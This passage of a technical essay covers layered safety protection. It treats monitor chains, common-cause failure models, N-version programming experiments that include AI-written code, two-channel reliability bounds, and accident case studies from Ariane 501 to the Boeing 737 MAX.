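These allegations come from a witness for one side, and they did not persuade NHTSA. In its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016), the agency objected that the experts had identified no precise cause and had not reproduced the alleged defects in testing. It added that the conditions they proposed did not lead to sudden acceleration when simulated. The test in which the car passed 90 is consistent with that last objection, because killing Task X froze a throttle that was already open, and opening a closed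 throttle takes a further fault.

That gap matters for a crash in which the driver was braking. A driver who is already braking has normally released the accelerator, so if the task died then, the throttle would stay almost closed. If the driver brakes after the task has died, the chip's check should close the throttle. Barr replied that a single memory error could spread, killing the task and also opening the throttle, but he did not identify a bug that had done this. The plaintiffs' other software expert, Koopman (2014), took 150-foot skid marks as a sign that the throttle had been open during braking, but the marks do not show what opened it.

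The evidence that the monitors had gaps is much stronger than the evidence that the gaps caused crashes. Killing a task in a real car tests a watchdog directly, while the account of the crash depends on a chain of events that nobody observed. In 2016, NHTSA denied a petition prompted by a different crash, which it blamed on a driver pressing the wrong pedal, but it stated that the denial was not a finding that no defect existed. Inspecting the cars cannot resolve the question because, as NASA pointed out, they kept no record of what the software had been doing, and a restart removed the traces.

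### Where the chain can end

A chain of monitors can end in a component simple enough to analyse completely. A watchdog is little more than a counter, and the chip that sends the questions in the E-Gas concept needs only a list of questions, the answers and a clock. If the last monitor has to be a program, engineers can try to prove it correct.

Such a proof can expose conditions that the designers overlooked. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues considered a drone that follows another and has to brake before it gets too close. The proof worked only if the time between the monitor's checks was no longer than the drone's highest speed minus its lowest, divided by its braking deceleration. For speeds between 5 and 15 m/s and braking of 4 m/s², the limit is 2.5 seconds. The proof covers only the monitor's logic, so someone still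 has to check the sensor, the processor and the wiring.

The chain of monitors can also end with a physical device that needs no software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve or a guard door that breaks a motor's circuit when it opens. In the Camry, the brakes filled this role, and NASA found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable them. But the brakes still depended partly on the throttle, because the engine supplies the vacuum that helps the driver press the brake pedal, and pumping the pedal with the throttle wide open uses up that vacuum. The car could still slow down from 30 miles per hour, but the driver might have to push with a force of about 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person.

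The third way is to make the safe state the default. The Camry's throttle motor needed continuous permission from both processors, and without power a spring held the throttle nearly closed. A dead processor or a broken wire would therefore stop the motor. This makes many latent failures obvious. The method fails if the permission signal sticks on, so some designs require a signal that keeps alternating, which a stuck signal cannot do. An aircraft's flight controls have no such safe default, so its designers have to provide another working computer.

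### The cost of another link

A machine that defaults to the safe state also stops when only the monitor has failed. Every extra link in the chain adds more of these false stops. Suppose each link in a car's chain stops the engine by mistake once in 100,000 hours. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would then have 4,000 false stops per link every year, and some of these would happen in the fast lane of a motorway.

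Each monitor added to the chain prevents fewer accidents than the one before it but causes just as many false stops. Suppose the controllers in those million cars make 100 dangerous errors a year, and the first monitor catches 99 of them. A second monitor that detects nine in ten of the first one's failures prevents 0.9 accidents a year. A third can prevent at most the remaining 0.1, and it adds another 4,000 false stops. Engineers can reduce false stops by requiring an error to persist before a monitor acts, but this delays the response to a real fault. They can also require two monitors to agree before stopping the engine, but then one failed monitor can block the other.

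## How much risk does each added layer remove?

A second monitor prevents fewer accidents the more often it fails at the same time as the first. If each monitor misses one dangerous error in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will miss the same error once in a million. A third such monitor would lower the figure to one in a billion. This reasoning is suspect because it implies that engineers could meet any safety target by adding enough mediocre monitors.

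### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a chemical plant fits two identical trips to a tank, and each has a probability of failure on demand of one in a thousand. The same sludge can clog both sensors, or a technician who misreads the manual can set both trips too high. The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a fixed fraction *β* of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable every layer at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two layers that each fail with probability *p*:

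P(both fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If *β* is 5 per cent, the shared causes contribute 50 joint failures per million demands, and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute 0.9. The total is about 51 per million, roughly fifty times the one per million expected if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands, two layers | Three layers |
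|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

A third identical trip hardly helps, because it reduces only the joint failures that occur when independent faults coincide. Cutting *β* from 5 to 1 per cent, perhaps by using a different type of sensor and a different maintenance team, prevents more than forty times as many joint failures as adding the third trip.

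The model is crude because a real shared cause may disable two layers but not the third, and because engineers have to estimate *β* from experience or judgement. The model is least useful for software, where two copies of one program share every bug. Engineers who want protection against bugs have to use different programs, as Airbus does, and then find out how differently those programs fail.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

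In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Supporters in the early 1980s often assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

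Students at two American universities wrote programs from the specification of a simple anti-missile program, which had to examine radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. The 27 finished programs then ran on a million further inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

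Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees means a straight line just as zero does. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

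Much of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and his former students. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. The programs in an earlier study by the critics failed on 27 per cent, although those inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Knight and Leveson also objected that the critics' newer study had not tested for independence, and that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms so closely that the programs had little room to differ.

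The best reply to the critics is a replication led by NASA. It tested 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also found that the failures were not independent. Neither experiment shows whether this holds for professional teams and large programs.

Diversity still greatly reduced failures. Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a voting group of three on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for groups would have been about one. Reliability also varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an engineer with one particular group cannot assume that it will perform as well as the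 average.

### Programs written by AI

Such experiments used to be rare because writing the same program many times took a lot of work. AI has removed most of that work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment from its original specification, using 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

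Of those 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. The others still tended to fail together. Two or more of them failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was in a condition about the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs from several tools, in all three languages, contained this mistake.

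Ron and colleagues also formed every voting group of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group failed 131 times, so they conclude that the method is useful. But much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Among the groups, 68 per cent never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting therefore worked very well against a mistake that only one member made but hardly helped once two members shared it.

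Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used more varied tasks, having 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24 per cent. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made only a small one.

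The failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a backup would be most useful. The models were small or old by late-2026 standards, and Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failure patterns differed more from those of other models. The programs that Ron and colleagues tested came partly from newer models and still failed together, but they all solved the same problem. Neither study shows how much diversity the best current models would provide on large, realistic systems.

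### Why separate teams fail together

Programmers who never communicate can make the same mistake because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee expressed this mathematically in 1985. They defined the difficulty of a demand as the probability that a program would fail on it, if someone picked the program at random from all those a given development process might produce. If a program fails on an unknown demand, the demand is probably a difficult one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

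Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If *θ*A and *θ*B are the difficulties of a demand for channels A and B, and *p*A and *p*B are the channels' average failure probabilities, then

P(both fail) = *p*A*p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B)

The covariance is the average of *θ*A × *θ*B over all demands, minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both channels, and negative if demands that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other.

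Suppose a reactor's protection system faces only two kinds of demand, slow leaks and burst pipes. The table compares two designs for channel B, both with the same average reliability as channel A.

| Demand | Share of demands | Channel A fails | Channel B fails, similar design | Channel B fails, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak | 90% | Never | Never | 1 in 900 |
| Burst pipe | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Never |
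| All demands | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With the similar design, both channels fail on one burst pipe in 10,000. Since bursts make up a tenth of the demands, the joint failure probability is one in 100,000, or ten per million. The product of the channels' average failure probabilities accounts for one of those ten, and the covariance for the other nine. The joint failure probability is therefore ten times the product of the averages, even though the channels fail independently on any given burst. With the different design, the channels never fail together, so the covariance is minus one per million, which exactly cancels the product.

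When both teams use the same process, the two difficulties are equal, so the covariance becomes a variance and cannot be negative. Separate teams alone therefore cannot do better than independence on average, and they match it only if every demand is equally difficult. In a contrived example with five kinds of demand, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a single program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands and a pair on 0.37 per cent. If the two programs failed independently, the pair would fail on about 0.003 per cent.

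Requiring the teams to use different methods can reduce the covariance and, as Littlewood and Miller prove, can in theory make it negative. One natural way to try this is to use sensors that measure different physical quantities, because a change that is hard to detect in the pressure may be obvious in the temperature. If the difficulty lies in the geometry, as the circle mistake suggests, using a different programming language is less likely to help.

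The formula helps explain joint failures but can rarely be used to predict them, because measuring the difficulty of each demand would take many independently written programs and a real project has two or three. Testing the finished pair directly is possible only for modest reliability targets. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a thousand takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and one in ten thousand takes about 46,000. By the same calculation, one in a million would take about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

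### A second channel that may be perfect

In the early 1990s, assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had to judge two protection systems, either of which could shut the reactor down. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) presents a method for assessing such pairs that does not require the covariance.

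They ask for the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, which means that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. If *p*A is the probability that channel A fails on a demand, and *q*B is the probability that channel B is imperfect, then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *q*B

The reactor shuts down if A works, and if A fails, a perfect B still shuts it down. Disaster is possible only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst in that case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of disaster is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

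Those two probabilities can be multiplied because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. A burst pipe may be harder for A to handle than a slow leak, but it does not change whether B's design is perfect. In the covariance formula, the method replaces B's varying difficulty with a constant, and the covariance of anything with a constant is zero.

The result means that even moderate confidence that a simple channel is perfect can greatly reduce the bound on the pair's failure probability. Suppose A fails once in a thousand demands. If engineers know only that B also fails once in a thousand, the pair might still fail once in a thousand, because B might fail on the same demands as A. If they can justify a 99 per cent probability that B is perfect, the bound falls to one in 100,000.

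Evidence for that 99 per cent could include a mathematical proof that the channel meets its specification, a careful review of the specification and a long series of tests without a failure. One failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the engineers must replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that probabilities of imperfection between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand are credible, but concede that nobody has experience assessing them.

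They also add a term *C* for doubts that affect both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, so that the bound becomes approximately

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*A × *q*B

Their example uses one in 100,000 for *C*, one in 1,000 for *p*A and one in 100 for *q*B. The result is about two in 100,000, half of it from *C*. If both *p*A and *q*B improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Shared doubts limit a diverse pair as shared causes limit identical trips in the beta-factor model. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause failure, however good the evidence looks.

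### The price of false alarms

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also do so when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to a monitor that watches a working controller and can raise an alarm. The risk per hour is at most

*c*₁(*M*₁ + *F*A*q*₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *F*B*q*₂)

The first half covers dangerous failures that the monitor misses, where *c*₁ is the cost of each such failure, *F*A is the rate at which the controller fails, and *q*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures. The second half covers false alarms, where *c*₂ is the cost of each one, *q*₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise them at all, and *F*B is how often it does so if it can. *M*₁ and *M*₂ account for parts that the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

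The monitor reduces missed failures even if the claim for it is modest, because the controller seldom fails. If *q*₁ is one in a thousand, only a thousandth of the original risk remains, leaving out shared parts. The controller's reliability does not limit false alarms, because the monitor runs all the time and could raise one at any moment. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that *q*₂ may have to be as low as one in a million if a false alarm is dangerous. One in a thousand may be enough if tests can show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

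Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance (*q*₂) that the monitor is imperfect, and that an imperfect monitor would stop a car by mistake once in a thousand hours. Multiplying the two gives an average of one false stop per million hours, or 400 a year for a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year. But all the cars run the same program, so the fleet has a 99.9 per cent chance of no false stops and a 0.1 per cent chance of about 400,000 a year. A manufacturer that can quickly disable or replace the monitor could accept this risk more easily than one that cannot.

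The harm from a false alarm depends on what the monitor does next. A warning light that sends pilots to a checklist does little harm. But on an Airbus A300 in 1997, a monitor wrongly classified the violent rolling of the stalled aircraft as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

### Beliefs that depend on each other

Nobody knows *p*A or *q*B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be connected. If the complex channel fails in a test because its programmers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor has reason to wonder whether the designers of the simple channel misunderstood it too. Multiplying the two best estimates would then understate the risk. The term *C* is one way to allow for this, but the assessor must then put a number on all the connected doubts.

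Littlewood and Povyakalo found an alternative that needs no assumption about how the beliefs are connected. They summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that *p*A is below one in ten thousand, and 90 per cent confident that *q*B is too, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the pair fails less than once in a hundred million demands. The remaining 15 per cent doubt is large compared with one in a hundred million, and the method gives no limit on how often the pair might fail if that doubt is justified.

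Perfection is also hard to establish by testing, because a channel that fails once in a billion demands will pass the same tests as a perfect one. In the worst case consistent with an assessor's limited initial beliefs, even an endless series of successful tests would not increase confidence in perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in a paper on two-channel protection systems, therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some small threshold *ε*. If *q*B is now the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

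P(both fail) ≤ *ε*(1 − *q*B) + *p*A × *q*B

The extra term covers the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel, on the assumption that A fails on the same demands. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a reactor that needs protection about twice a year for 50 years. A channel that fails once in ten thousand demands has a 99 per cent chance of handling all 100 demands without failing, so it is almost as good as perfect for that reactor.

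But that threshold is too loose to support a strong claim about the pair. With *p*A at one in a thousand and *q*B at one in a hundred, it gives a bound of about 11 in 100,000, compared with one in 100,000 for the original method. Lowering *ε* to one in a million reduces the bound to about 1.1 in 100,000, but gathering evidence for such a low threshold is much harder. Zhao and colleagues find that the new method is less pessimistic than the old one for some combinations of values, partly because it lets successful tests raise the assessor's confidence.

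### Hazards that the specification omits

Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of any dangerous failure, but a proof can only show that a program meets its written specification. The monitor on the A300 met its specification, which treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of bad data, but the stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that such a rule works better in some situations than in others. The rule therefore has a reliability that can vary with the demand, and it makes no sense to call it perfect or imperfect. The argument that justified multiplying the two probabilities does not apply to it.

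The car from the first section has the same problem. Suppose its planner makes a dangerous mistake on one demand in a thousand, and a flawless proof shows that its monitor will brake in time for a wall. If 5 per cent of the planner's dangerous mistakes involve cyclists who approach from the side, the monitor will miss them all, and the car will be in danger on at least 5 demands in 100,000. This is the same figure that a 5 per cent common cause produced for the identical trips. A stronger proof or a second copy of the monitor would not change it. Assessors can include omitted hazards in *C*, but hazards that nobody has thought of are the hardest to quantify.

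A better choice of rule can reduce the gap. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case, the argument for why the whole system is safe, instead of from the detailed requirements of the component it watches, since those requirements may contain the original mistake. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel while other tanks still held plenty, because faulty computers could not get their commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor check how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem long before the engines stopped.

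## What happens when one layer fails?

When one protective layer fails, the others may stop the error, repeat it or make it worse. Investigators have traced which of these happened in five aerospace failures and one car crash, sometimes timing events to a fraction of a second. These cases show how layered protection fails but give little indication of how often, because a fault that a backup stops is seldom investigated.

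### Ariane 501: the backup repeats the error

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, lifted off on 4 June 1996 and broke up about half a minute later. It carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its motion and calculated its speed and position. One sent this data to the main computer, and the other ran at the same time so that it could take over immediately.

An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to a single conversion. The software in both units turned a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The code came from the Ariane 4, where the value had always stayed small enough. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the conversion failed. The standby unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later, so the main computer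 had no working unit to switch to.

The active unit's last output was a diagnostic message. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket turned across the airflow and began to break up, and its self-destruct system then destroyed it, as designed.

Shutting a unit down and switching to its twin is a good response to the random hardware faults the designers had in mind, but it doesn't help with a design error that both units contain. The board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimates. The calculation that failed was needed only to align the unit before lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight because this had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. The programmers had left three of the seven variables at risk unprotected,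 including the one in this calculation, partly to limit the load on the processor.

In the beta-factor model, *β* was 100 per cent for this fault, so the standby unit added weight and cost but no protection against it.

### Qantas 72: a protection acts on false data

Identical units are a reasonable defence against a fault that occurs in only one of them. The Airbus A330 operating Qantas flight 72 had such a fault on 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. One of its three air data and inertial units began sending brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. About two minutes later the aircraft pitched down by itself and lost 650 feet. Within three minutes it pitched down again, less violently. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counted at least 110 injured passengers and nine injured crew members, some of whom had hit the ceiling.

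The flight computers had a filter for bad angle-of-attack readings. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2, whose sensors are on opposite sides of the nose, because averaging cancels the effect of air coming from one side. If either reading differed too much from the median of the three units' readings, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the reading stayed that far off for more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.

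This filter stopped a single short spike or a reading that was wrong for a long time, but not two short spikes about 1.2 seconds apart. SIDC, the Belgian solar research centre, also describes this pattern in its article *Single Event Upset*. The first spike started the hold, and the second arrived just as the hold ended, when the computers accepted the current reading. They calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and lowered the nose.

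The readings needed to reject the spike were available the whole time, and taking the middle of the three would have discarded it. For those few seconds, the aircraft would have been safer without stall protection. The ATSB knew of no other case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, far more than any test programme could provide. Airbus changed the filter afterwards.

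The cause of the unit's spikes is still unknown. SIDC says the investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist who advised the investigation, disagrees. In Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray*, he says that the question was left open and that a particle strike was the likely cause. The ATSB did leave the question open in its final report. It judged the other triggers it examined unlikely, but found too little evidence to decide whether a particle had struck the unit.

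### Air France 447: the protections disappear together

Airbus usually designs its aircraft to remove limits that depend on sensor data when that data is doubtful. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, met ice crystals at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The crystals blocked its three airspeed probes, which were all the same model, at almost the same time.

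The computers detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, so this layer worked. The autopilot and automatic thrust then disconnected, and the aircraft switched to alternate law, which lacked the angle-of-attack limit that protects against a stall. One shared cause had removed the speed readings, the autopilot and the stall protection within seconds. Two pilots who had been monitoring a quiet night flight then had to fly the aircraft while the captain was resting.

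France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the rest from the flight recorders. The first officer who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft stalled, fell with its nose still raised, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

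The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which amounts to setting a known nose angle and thrust and waiting, but they never called for it. According to the BEA, neither first officer had received high-altitude training in flying by hand or in handling unreliable airspeed. The captain came back after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft's state was already hard to understand from the instruments.

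The stall warning made this worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to trigger it. The speed readings had recovered within about a minute, but the change to alternate law was latched, so the stall protection did not return.

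The designers had counted on the pilots as the next layer, and these pilots were not ready for that role. The accident does not show that the aircraft should have kept its stall protection, even though its angle-of-attack sensors were working. The angle at which a wing stalls at that height also depends on speed, and Qantas 72 had shown eight months earlier how dangerous stall protection can be when it acts on wrong data.

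Airbus has since offered changes that address several of these weaknesses. Its *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists a stall warning that stays active at any speed, and its *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a backup speed calculated from angle of attack, weight and load factor, so pilots still have a speed reading when the probes are blocked. This backup is diversity in the strict sense, and it activates more than once a day across the fleet.

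### JetBlue 1230: an upgrade brings a new weakness

An A320 in alternate law has lost its stall limit, so it needs another safeguard against a pilot pulling back too long. Airbus provided one in L104, a software version for the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). In alternate law, L104 limits how far the nose can rise, which Airbus says delays a possible stall when the pilot holds the stick back. Airbus says L104 also keeps the envelope protections available after both of the computers that handle the rudder have failed.

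On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the preliminary findings reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

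The investigators have published only part of the sequence of events. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue told the FAA that flight data showed the cause was ELAC 2, the computer that normally controls pitch. If ELAC 2's two halves disagree, ELAC 1 should take over. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice based on early US information, says that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that this "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover".

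The word "during" can be read two ways. The faulty computer may have pushed the nose down until the switchover ended the fault, in which case the backup worked, but too late to protect anyone not wearing a seat belt. Or the switchover itself may have disturbed the aircraft, although the standby computer is supposed to take over with hardly a jerk. Either way, the autopilot stayed engaged and recovered the flight path, so one layer did contain the fault.

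Four weeks later the incident grounded much of the world's A320 fleet. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, reported that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, which took about three hours. Regulators made the instruction compulsory the same day. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025).

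FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported at the time that the investigations had reached no firm conclusion, and half the fleet was stopped on a suspicion. Acting before the investigations concluded seems right. Going back to L103+ disrupted the airlines for a few days and removed an extra safeguard that the aircraft had flown without for decades, while not going back could have led to a broken aeroplane.

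#### The radiation explanation

When it announced the measures, Airbus (2025) said that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The suspected mechanism is a particle that flips a bit in the computer. SIDC reports that Airbus engineers tried several scenarios on a test simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except a particle strike. This explanation could still be wrong if the real cause was not among the scenarios they tested.

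The Sun is an unlikely cause. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), called the reference to intense solar radiation puzzling, because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. The large increase came on 11 November, when levels at cruising height briefly reached almost ten times normal. SIDC and Dyer therefore consider a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause.

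A cosmic ray can arrive on any day, so this version fits the data better, but it is also hard to test. The November storm offers a little evidence. Most of the vulnerable aircraft presumably still had L104 when it struck, since Airbus ordered the change only on 28 November. Yet the European Space Agency's *When the Sun disrupts flight* quotes the agency's space weather coordinator as saying that no major effects on aviation had been reported. This suggests that such upsets are rare even in strong radiation. It does not refute the explanation, because the storm's peak was short and a particle has to hit the right bit at the right moment.

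Official wording has become more careful since the first announcement. The US investigators refer to "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued by the European regulator EASA in July 2026, attributes the problem to a possible malfunction of the affected computer and does not mention radiation. The directive still bars L104 from the aircraft concerned, but permits later versions that Airbus approves. The NTSB published a preliminary report from its investigation, ENG26LA004, in January 2026. The investigation was still open in August, without a finding of probable cause.

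Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales. They claim that JetBlue knew of a recurring glitch involving the ELACs, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. If the same aircraft had shown the fault before, a single cosmic ray would be a poor explanation, but nobody has yet proved the claim.

#### Guesses about the software

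Airbus has not publicly explained why L104 was more vulnerable than L103+, and the available explanations are guesses by outside specialists. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, Daniels (2025) guessed that the developers had added a function without protecting the critical data it used. Daniels also suspects a lack of cross-checking between channels.

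Ladkin (2025), a safety researcher in the same discussion, offered two other guesses. The hardware sold with L104 might be more susceptible to particles, or L104 might contain new actions that depend on a value a particle can corrupt. Airbus' alert counts against the hardware guess, because on many aircraft mechanics only had to load the old software into the same computers. The second guess is compatible with Daniels'. A full explanation must also account for why the alert's first version covered only aircraft with new engines, upturned wingtips or a function that reduces the load on the wings, and left out other A320s that run L104.

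Whatever the details, the incident shows that adding to a protective layer also adds things that can go wrong. L104's pitch limit matters only after several failures, which a given aircraft may never have, but the weakness that came with L104 was present on every flight and in thousands of aircraft at once.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a protection that keeps acting

The JetBlue aircraft corrected itself within seconds, but on the Boeing 737 MAX a false command returned each time the pilots corrected it. The command came from MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a function Boeing added because larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack became high in manual flight with the flaps up.

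The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the trim motor from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column. Boeing bypassed this cut-out for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the pilots' usual defence was weaker too.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with a newly installed sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, contained the failure by switching off the electric trim motor and trimming by hand, and flew on to Jakarta. But Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain's maintenance report left out the continuous stall warning and the use of the cut-off switches, and mechanics cleared the aircraft without replacing the sensor.

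The next morning another crew flew it as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the trim switch on the control column to raise it, and about five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS started again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The stabiliser moved further nose-down with each cycle, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped the crew or the mechanics, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

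Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and respond as they would to any runaway trim motor, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic, and a single sensor seemed acceptable. The NTSB objected in 2019 that Boeing had tested a moving stabiliser without the alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. On flight 610, the captain's control column shook throughout, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

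After the crash, Boeing told pilots about the cut-off switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after take-off, and the crew used the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the manual trim wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian and US investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed, but the cause makes little difference to the design of MCAS, since a worn part and a bird strike would have had the same effect.

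Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ too much. It acts once for each real rise in the angle of attack, and it can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column. This last change limits the total effect, whereas the original version limited only the size of each movement, so repeated movements could add up.

### Uber in Tempe: three layers that were not there

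On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car nominally had three defences beyond ordinary driving: Uber's emergency response, Volvo's automatic emergency braking and a human operator at the wheel.

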